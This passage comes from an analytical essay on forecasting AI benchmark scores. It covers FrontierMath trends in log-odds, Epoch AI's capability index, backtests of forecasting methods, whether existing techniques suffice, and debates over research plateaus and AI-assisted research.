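With the published scores, every forecast is below 94%. The two straight lines are close together, which is normal between about 20% and 80%, where the S-curve is nearly straight. With the adjusted scores, the line in points goes above 100%, and the line in log-odds matches or slightly exceeds the actual result.

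The match is partly luck. A forecaster at the end of 2025 didn't know about the errors, so they couldn't have made the adjustment. The ceiling of 57% is an assumption, since some faulty problems may have been solvable as written. It is consistent, though, with the 50% that Epoch AI measured for GPT-5.4 Pro on the old version in March 2026. The calculation still suggests that much of the apparent surprise in 2026 came from the answer key and that underlying progress in log-odds was fairly steady.

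Two scores are too few to show which forecasting rule is better, because any rule with a starting level and a slope can fit both exactly. Luck in individual runs gives each score a standard error of up to two or three points, which alone would widen the 82% forecast to a range of roughly 66% to 92%. Epoch AI also raised its token budget in November 2025, probably for Tiers 1–3 as well as Tier 4. If so, the larger budget would account for part of the rise from 19% to 40%.

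The starting score also depends on who ran the test. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini solved over 32% of the problems in OpenAI's harness but 11% in Epoch AI's. OpenAI had also claimed about 24% for its o3 model in December 2024, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, so a published score above 19% existed half a year before the panel's survey. A log-odds line from that 24% through the 40% gives 53% for September 2026 instead of 82%, solely because it starts from a different first point.

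### A capability index

A single benchmark can measure progress for only a short time, because most systems score near zero when it is new and near the ceiling soon afterwards. A capability index covers a longer period by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes.

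Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose ability *C* equals the benchmark's difficulty *D* scores 50%. The slope *α* depends on how much the problems vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, *α* is large, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing nearly everything to solving nearly everything. This is the same formula that converts log-odds back into a score, with *L* = *α*(*C* − *D*). If ability rises steadily, the log-odds on every benchmark therefore rise in a straight line, though faster on some than on others. This is the best theoretical reason for preferring log-odds to points.

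Ho and colleagues estimate *C*, *D* and *α* together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, because none of the three can be observed directly. They choose the values that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The method works because the same models are tested on several benchmarks. Suppose a model scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both slopes equal 1. Its ability is 1.39 units above the difficulty of the old test and 1.39 below that of the new one, so the new test is 2.77 units harder. Another model that takes only the new test and scores 50% should score about 94% on the old one. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues include only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

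The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty, for example, changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index rescales the values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, gets 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. One original unit equals about 24 index points.

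On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation. Anthropic's Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability implies and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, whereas Google's Gemini models do better there. A single number can't represent such differences, so an index forecast is least reliable for a benchmark that depends on an unusual skill. Ho and colleagues also warn that they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where nearly all the scores are low and it is hard to tell where the steep part of the curve begins.

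The data don't establish that scores follow an S-curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted left-out scores about equally well. The main advantage of log-odds over percentage points is therefore that they behave sensibly near 0% and 100%. Actual benchmark scores provide only limited evidence for using them.

### From an index value to a benchmark score

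To forecast a score, someone projects the index to the target date and puts the result into the formula with the benchmark's estimated difficulty and slope. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence published such a forecast around the start of 2026. The top score on the index was then 154, for Gemini 3 Pro, and had recently been growing by 15.5 points a year. The newsletter forecast 169 for the end of 2026, about one more year of growth at that pace, and converted this to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. It then lowered its estimate to perhaps 80% because progress should slow as a test approaches saturation. But the S-curve already includes that slowdown, so subtracting another five percentage points requires a separate reason, such as a suspicion that some problems were faulty.

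The conversion from index to score can be roughly reconstructed from later figures. In Epoch AI's index table, which runs to August 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro has an index of 158.55. It scored 50% on the old version of Tiers 1–3, so that version's difficulty, the index at which a model scores 50%, is about 158.5. For an index of 169 to give a score of 85%, or 1.73 in log-odds, each index point must add about 0.17 to the log-odds. On that curve, a year's growth of 14 points would raise a model's score from 50% to 91%.

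By June 2026 the index had reached 162.5 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, almost exactly the 162.6 given by the newsletter's trend of 154 plus 15.5 points a year. The rebuilt curve predicts about 66% on Tiers 1–3 for a model at that level, but Fable 5 scored 87%. It took the corrected test, which was easier to score on than the version used for the curve. A forecast can therefore be right about the index and far off on the benchmark. If a forecaster reports only the final score, readers can't tell which of the two steps failed.

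The index values are also estimates. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, each end of that interval is nearly three months of progress away from the central estimate.

### Testing the statistical forecasts

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares its predictions with what happened later. Ho and colleagues did this for their index by drawing a straight line through the leading models' scores up to the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line's predictions were slightly too low. Every model that set a new high after the cut-off was a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and none of the data behind the line came from such models. They chose the date because it was the worst moment for their method. The small error under those conditions is some evidence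 that straight lines work well for predicting the index, although this was only one test over one year.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They tested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks to find out which information best predicts the scores of leading models. Each method starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. Two methods use an S-curve to predict a benchmark score directly from that information. The other four first use a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then use an S-curve to convert that measure into a score.

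Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The other, PC-1, is a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. They divided the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical errors (root mean square) for the leading models.

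| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Forecasting from release date through an intermediate measure worked best, which gives some support to the capability index's two-step approach. But some of the test periods were only two months long, so the errors of eight or nine points are probably smaller than longer forecasts would produce.

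For their real predictions, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, since both are public for nearly all leading models. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench for January 2026. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks on which the supplied starting code scores 0, a strong reference solution scores 1, and better solutions can score above 1. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made separate forecasts for a simple harness of their own and for the best public ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified nearly doubled between the two, from about 33% in the simple harness to 62.2% in the best public one.

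| Benchmark | Forecast, simple harness | Forecast, best public harness | Result near the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | above 1 |

The results for Cybench and RE-Bench come from Planned Obsolescence, which reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks on a benchmark that, judging by its size, must be Cybench. That is 16 points above the higher forecast. Leading systems also passed a score of 1 on RE-Bench about a year before the central estimate of December 2026. This was still inside the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so falling inside it is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. The RE-Bench forecast also relied on runs with little effort to get the best out of the models, so some of the gap comes from better harnesses.

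The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was somewhat too high, though the benchmark's faulty test cases may have made 87% unreachable without leaked answers. Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low, because their data mostly predated reasoning models and left out the gains from inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. Two of the three forecasts were too low.

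### Where the trend line begins

Each of these methods needs a starting date for its trend, and for AI in the mid-2020s that choice often matters more than the shape of the curve. Epoch AI finds that the best index value rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its later table gives 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for other models.

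Gemini 3 Pro was at 154 in November 2025. From there, the older rate of 8 points a year gives about 158 for June 2026, and the newer rate gives between 162 and 163. The actual value was 162.5. On the rebuilt curve for the old version of Tiers 1–3, the two forecasts correspond to scores of 49% and 66%, a gap of 17 percentage points after only seven months.

In hindsight the newer rate was clearly the better choice, but this was harder to see at the time. When Ho and colleagues used a computer search to find a change of pace in their data, they found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they required to count it as an acceleration. The same procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. In early 2025, forecasters had only a few months of evidence from reasoning models and good reason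 to think the pace might slow again. Todd writes that many of his forecasts from that period were halfway between the slow and fast trends, and therefore too low.

More data has since strengthened the case for a break in the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to curves that reach infinity on a finite date, to four measures of AI ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and tested how well it predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. There was a jump between the lines, and the one for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did about as well, so it is still unclear how fast growth will be from here.

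One of the three measures is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people, not the model. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 4 hours and 49 minutes, though the model will fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. A stricter version requires an 80% success rate and gives shorter horizons.

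A time horizon has no ceiling at 100%, so forecasters extend a straight line in its logarithm, which assumes a constant doubling time. Ho and colleagues cite METR's finding that this doubling time may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. They also found that their index predicts the time horizon fairly well. A year's growth at their estimated rate multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months.

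Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in November 2025, a doubling time of 7 months gives about 18 hours at the end of 2026, and one of 4 months gives about 47 hours. Planned Obsolescence forecast 24 hours for that date, which implies a doubling time of 5.7 months. The newsletter also noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. Although time horizons have no upper limit, METR could run out of tasks hard enough to measure them, and its results would then not show which doubling time was right.

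The faster trend may not apply to every subject. Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, tests whether models can write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its data best. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and companies can therefore train models on huge numbers of problems. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. Even so, a forecaster who applies the post-2024 rate to a test of legal writing, for example, is assuming that the acceleration extends to work that computers cannot easily mark.

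## Whether existing methods are enough

A forecaster who extends a trend line still needs a reason to expect scores to keep rising. The usual reason is that known techniques will keep raising them. People mean at least three things by this, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

### Three claims

The usage claim is that today's systems would already reach the high score if people used them better, with longer answers, more attempts or a better harness. The scale claim is that current training methods are enough once a company applies them with more computation and data. The refinement claim is that researchers will reach the score by steadily improving current methods, which centre on large language models, without replacing them.

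The claim that better use of current models would raise scores is the easiest to test. Researchers can give a current model a large budget, many attempts and the best available harness. If the model never solves a problem in hundreds of attempts, better use probably won't help it solve that problem. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis of FrontierMath was a test of this kind, but errors in the answer key made the result too pessimistic.

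Researchers test the scale claim by comparing models that differ mainly in size. The claim becomes doubtful if scores stop rising as computation grows, or rise so slowly that nobody could afford the necessary computation before the deadline. Hendrycks and colleagues made the second objection when they published MATH in 2021, arguing that making models larger would be an impractical way to reach a high score on its own and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

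The claim that refining existing methods will be enough is the hardest to refute, because people can call whatever technique eventually works a refinement. A forecaster can prevent this by specifying in advance what would not count, such as a system whose main component is not a language model. The claim then loses support if several generations of better language models keep failing on the same problems, or if scores rise only after someone builds a system that doesn't count as a refinement.

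Someone who accepts the usage claim should also accept the other two, since a company that can already reach the score needs neither scale nor refinement. "Existing methods are enough" is therefore least likely to be true if it means the usage claim and most likely if it means the refinement claim. Forecasters rarely specify which claim their estimate is for.

### How known techniques raise a score

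More training computation is the most familiar route. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a huge body of text and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. With more computation it can have more parameters and process more text, and whatever helps it predict a worked solution also helps it write one. Ho and colleagues describe the effect on their ability scale as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

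where *F* is the training computation, *k* determines how much ability a given increase in computation buys, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. Their average estimate of *k* is 0.168. Ten times the computation then adds 0.39 units, or about nine points on the published capability index. On the curve rebuilt earlier for the old version of FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, that would take a model from 50% to about 83%. The next nine points would again cost ten times as much.

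Specialised training data exposes a model to more material in one subject. Ordinary web text, for example, contains little mathematics, and software that cleans web pages often destroys the formulas. Developers can collect mathematical text with the formulas intact and continue training the model on it.

Step-by-step reasoning works because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more computation than answering at once, and it can use each partial result in the next step.

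Voting means sampling many answers to the same problem and submitting the most common one. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10%. One attempt earns 0.3 points on average, but the most common answer among 500 attempts will almost certainly be right. But if one tempting wrong answer appears in 40% of attempts, it will nearly always win, and voting will lower the expected score from 0.3 to almost zero.

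A reliable checker is more powerful than a vote because only one attempt has to be correct. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. For proofs, mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers changes the model itself. In a common version, the model attempts a problem 16 times, and a program gives each attempt 1 if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. If four attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the successful attempts, which scored 0.75 above the average, more likely and the failed ones, which scored 0.25 below it, less likely. Over many problems, the model learns useful habits, such as checking a step or abandoning a bad approach. The method needs problems that the model can sometimes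 solve, because if all 16 attempts fail, there is no success to reinforce.

Tools and harnesses remove obstacles that have little to do with reasoning. A model that can run code makes fewer arithmetic errors, and software that summarises its earlier work lets it continue for longer than its memory would otherwise allow. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how large this effect can be.

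### Minerva

Google's Minerva combined several of these techniques, and *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports enough intermediate results to separate their effects. Google built Minerva by training PaLM, its general language model, further on mathematical web pages and scientific preprints. The previous best score on MATH was 6.9%. Minerva scored 50.3%, which forecasters had not expected until 2025.

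| Parameters | General model (PaLM) | With mathematical training text | With voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The base model accounted for 8.8 points of the final 50.3%, the mathematical text for 24.8 and voting for 16.7. In log-odds, the text added 1.66 and voting 0.69. This split depends on the order in which Google added the pieces, and voting might have added a different amount without the mathematical text. Step-by-step reasoning has no separate figure because the models in every column wrote out their solutions after seeing four worked examples.

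Size mattered less than the final score suggests. After extra training on mathematical text, the smallest model outscored a general model almost 70 times as large. The middle model with voting scored about ten points higher than the largest model did with a single answer. That comparison somewhat understates the effect of size, because the largest model received only about 26 billion tokens of the extra training, compared with 109 billion for the middle one. Voting raised scores by about 0.7 in log-odds at all three sizes.

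Minerva's support for the argument from existing methods depends on when the forecast was made. Researchers at Google published step-by-step prompting in January 2022 and a method of voting over the resulting answers in March, and PaLM followed in April. A forecaster in May 2022 could therefore have found every major component of Minerva in print. In August 2021 that was not yet possible, though none of the components was far from what researchers already did. Minerva thus supports the refinement claim for forecasts made as early as 2021, but it supports the narrower claims only for those made from the spring of 2022 onward.

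### MATH after Minerva

Better use of OpenAI's GPT-4 roughly doubled its score on MATH. *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 scored about 42% when it simply wrote out its reasoning, while a version that could run code scored about 70%. Asking that version to check its answers with code raised the score to about 74%, and taking a weighted vote over 16 solutions raised it to 84.3%. The public test problems may have leaked into GPT-4's training data, which would inflate all of these scores but can't easily explain the differences between them.

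MATH was thus mostly solved a year before companies released models trained to reason at length, so the argument from existing methods holds for MATH whether or not reasoning models count as a new method. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the leading models it tested solved under 2% of the problems. A month later, OpenAI claimed that o3, a reasoning model, had solved about a quarter of them. That gain supports the argument only if reasoning models don't count as a new method.

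### Whether o1 was a new method

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of these models, in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model's reasoning. *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement, reports results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school math competition. GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with a single attempt per problem and 83% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was used.

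This arguably counts as an existing method because its parts had already been published. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write solutions, kept the ones that led to correct answers, trained the model on those and repeated the process. Four months after o1's preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in its paper on the R1 model that rewarding a base model for correct final answers in the right format was enough to raise its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. The company had published the reinforcement learning algorithm in early 2024.

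However, nobody had publicly shown gains of this size from those parts before, and Ho and colleagues call the arrival of reasoning models a "paradigm shift". Their ability estimates allow a rough comparison with ordinary scaling. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time and had no training in long reasoning. It scored 0.32 units above GPT-4o, while the earlier o1 scored 0.51 above GPT-4o. Even the smaller o1-mini beat GPT-4.5. This suggests that progress would have been slower with ordinary scaling alone, although the comparison is imperfect because o1 also used more computation on each answer.

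o1 is best described as a new method built from existing parts. It was more than a larger or better-tuned version of anything published, so the scale claim, made about FrontierMath in the summer of 2024, gets little support from what followed. The refinement claim does well, because o1 is still a language model and its training extends familiar techniques. There is a further complication for anyone who counts techniques "in use" as existing. OpenAI must have been using this one internally before September 2024, when outside forecasters could not have known how well it worked.

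Whether o1 is called an existing method or a new one does not change the probability of a high score. In the formula *pq* + (1 − *p*)*r*, calling it "existing" moves some probability from the second term to the first without changing the sum. But the label does affect who was right about the reasons. If o1 was new, sceptics who thought that hard mathematics needed another idea were right about that, but wrong to expect a long wait for it.

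How o1 came about also affects the next forecast. If it came from ordinary engineering, laboratories can probably produce more improvements like it, but if it was a rare discovery, the faster growth since 2024 may end once companies have exhausted it. Forecasts made after September 2024 avoid part of this problem because reasoning models already existed. In March 2025, Todd predicted that four methods would keep working through 2028: training on text, reinforcement learning, computation at answer time, and the software that turns models into agents. By October 2026 he judged that all four were still working. Companies publish little about their training, though, so some of the later gains may come from techniques that outsiders would call new.

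### How fast algorithms improve

If refinement is steady, researchers should be able to measure it. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls each year. If that factor is three, a result that took 900 units of computation takes 300 a year later and 100 the year after that.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
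|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) | about 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most capable models | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), most efficient models | about 9 | 3 to 40 |

The 2024 study measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict text. The 2025 estimates use the ability scale described earlier, and their range is so wide because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Ho and colleagues first estimate *k* from families of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, then credit better algorithms with the progress that computation does not explain. They had only three usable families, all from Meta's Llama series. Using Llama 2 alone gives a yearly factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. When *k* is low, more computation adds little ability, so the same observed progress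 implies a much larger saving in computation.

The estimate in units of ability is easier to use in a forecast. If training computation stayed constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, compared with 0.55 on the actual trend. That is about seven of the thirteen index points gained each year. On the rebuilt FrontierMath curve, a model scoring 50% would reach about 77% after a year of better algorithms alone and about 90% after a year on the actual trend. This assumes that researchers would find improvements just as fast without growing computing power for experiments, which is doubtful.

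Gundlach and colleagues (2025) question whether the improvement was steady. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. Their small-scale experiments and a survey of other work accounted for less than a 100-fold gain, which averages about 1.5 times a year. Most of the rest came from a single change, the move from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so it doesn't show up in small experiments.

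This finding partly supports the sceptics. The transformer was a new architecture in 2017, and a smooth average over eleven years can hide one large discovery. But gains from the transformer continued for years as companies trained larger models, and a forecaster in 2020 could have predicted them without assuming another invention.

### The Millennium Prize question

The hardest test of the refinement claim so far is a question about research mathematics, not a benchmark. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of seven problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gives forecasts from August and September 2025 of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems. The median expert estimated 10% by 2027, 20%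 by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and members of the public gave broadly similar answers.

The experts varied widely around those medians. For 2030, a quarter of them put the chance at 50% or more and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of estimates were at least 95% and the lowest tenth were at most 10%.

Much of the dispute was about methods. According to LEAP, most people with high forecasts expected incremental improvements to language models to be enough, especially when combined with Lean, specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, and human mathematicians. People with low forecasts often replied that language models could not do this kind of work at all. Several thought "entirely new architectures" were needed, such as neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. One expert in the field wrote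 that current AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy.

Reinforcement learning needs problems with a way to reward success, and a few sceptics doubted that anyone could supply such problems beyond the level of human experts. Their doubt is reasonable, but formal proof weakens it, because a program can check a proof that no human could have found.

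The wording of the question also lowered the forecasts. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the panel, explains his numbers in the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He read "solved" as requiring the Clay Institute's recognition, which comes at least two years after publication. To count by the end of 2027, a solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% mostly reflects the prize rules. Other forecasters may have ignored those rules and forecast only AI progress, so the panel's median may combine answers to two different questions.

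Todd gave 7% for 2027, partly for technical reasons. He expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need original insight.

### The Navier–Stokes claim and what followed

A year after the survey, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a vortex under a smooth outside force shrinks and speeds up without limit in a finite time. The official problem statement allows such a force.

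OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The group of agents that found the proof consisted of about 10,000 copies of the model working at once, and it took about 88 hours. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The effort on this problem produced around 130 billion tokens. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports OpenAI researchers' estimate that running the agents cost millions of dollars. Staff also steered the work by moving agents to Navier–Stokes after an encouraging result on a related problem and by passing useful findings between groups.

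Most of what OpenAI disclosed is about using a model better on an enormous scale, with many attempts, tools and an elaborate harness. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the model differed from its predecessors, so the announcement doesn't show whether a new training method was necessary. Using Lean doesn't make the system neurosymbolic in any strong sense, since GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean after the agents had found it.

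The proof passed Lean's check, but human verification was incomplete in December 2026. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) thought the 166-page paper was technically correct but found it very hard to learn from. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. According to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, humans had not yet verified the result as confidently as a later proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

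That later proof came on 20 November from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with an internal version of the company's Claude model. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is also one of the seven problems. Alpöge chose the approach, and by his account Claude then "far outpaced" him. An early report, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), noted that no outsider had yet confirmed that the code expresses the hypothesis correctly, which Lean cannot check by itself. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. The Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

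Under Mayland's reading, neither result can count before the autumn of 2028, so the 2027 question would resolve as "no". People who gave AI almost no chance would then score well on accuracy, even though AI had already produced a computer-checked proof. The 2030 question depends heavily on how quickly mathematicians publish and accept the proofs.

The sceptics' claim about methods has held up less well than their forecasts for 2027. No public description of either system mentions a replacement for language models. It is less clear whether the problems needed the deep new concepts that sceptics had in mind. The mathematician Martin Hairer told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and few people understand the AI proof well enough to judge how original it is.

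Another of OpenAI's results suggests that some famous problems mainly needed more labour. In October the company announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics, and a committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

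## The plateau argument and the replies to it

A benchmark score can stop rising because research has reached a plateau or because few problems on the test are left to solve. Forecasters need to tell these cases apart, because a nearly solved test gives little information about how fast systems will improve on the next one.

### Flat scores and stalled research

In log-odds, a rise from 94% to 96% is about five times as large as one from 40% to 42%. Steady research could therefore explain a curve that flattens at 95%, but not one that flattens at 40%.

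Akhtar and colleagues call a cluster of low scores stagnation and list several possible causes: limits of the models, noise in the evaluation, a test too coarse to register small differences, and flaws in the problems themselves. Only the first would be a research plateau. In FrontierMath, errors in the old version of Tiers 1–3 probably capped the score at about 57%, so a model scoring 50% was much closer to the highest achievable score than it appeared.

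The simplest way to check whether research has stalled is to see whether scores have also stopped rising on newer, harder benchmarks and whether a capability index has leveled off. Epoch AI's index has risen faster since 2024 than it did before. A plateau could still begin at any time. People expect one for different reasons, and testing each reason requires different evidence.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

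Research may slow down because people find the easy ideas first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this effect in a range of industries, products and firms. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips about every two years. The doublings continued, but each one now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

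At that rate, each doubling takes about one-seventh more research than the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, the time per doubling would have grown from two years to four over five doublings, which would have taken roughly 13 years. Diminishing returns of this size slow progress gradually and would hardly affect a forecast for next year.

AI research could use up its easy ideas sooner than chip research because it moves faster. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months. If each doubling took one-seventh more work than the last, as with chips, and research effort stayed fixed, the first five doublings would take a little over four years and the sixth would take 15 months. That slowdown would matter for a forecast about 2030. But the penalty in AI may be quite different, and research effort has been growing. A plateau therefore requires ideas to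 get harder to find faster than research effort grows.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues chose an odd baseline. Chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again takes more people. This is a fair point about the word "harder", but it doesn't help an AI forecaster much, because ability rises roughly with the logarithm of efficiency. Steady gains on a benchmark therefore depend on steady doublings of efficiency, and Bloom and colleagues found that such doublings take more and more researchers.

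The NanoGPT speedrun, a small contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how much work it takes to find new ideas in AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have made training 33 times as fast. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the effort. Both approaches gave about 16 hours of work per 1% speed-up, and the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. At that rate, the whole 33-fold gain took about 5,600 hours, less than three years of one person's work. This average doesn't show whether later improvements took more work than earlier ones.

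### Whether AI research help makes up for harder ideas

AI systems can now do some of the research, which might make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this help would have to be. In its model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help people improve the algorithms faster.

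The calculation uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, *R* the rate at which research adds to it, and *C* the capability of AI systems. Progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

*e*(*R*, *A*) + *e*(*R*, *C*) × *e*(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term measures how past improvements affect the next ones. In industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1, which means diminishing returns. The product measures how much AI helps. If the total is below 1, growth slows unless people add more staff, computing power or other inputs.

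Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research would accelerate by its own effects alone if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made it at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. This rough estimate is below the threshold, although it seems to be rising.

A forecaster doesn't need AI help to cause a self-sustaining acceleration, because weaker help can still postpone a slowdown well past the date of most benchmark questions. Suppose the first term is 0.5, so that AI help must also contribute 0.5. Help at nine-fifteenths of the required strength contributes 0.3, for a total of 0.8. With fixed inputs, the growth rate would then halve only after a 32-fold gain in efficiency, compared with a fourfold gain if there were no AI help.

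Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and futurist, thinks AI's help with AI research is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of about 1.7. He relies partly on OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human intervention, OpenAI's models completed 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% time horizon on this work was roughly 15 minutes, and it was about the same in July as over the whole period since January. By comparison, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of three hours on METR's coding tasks.

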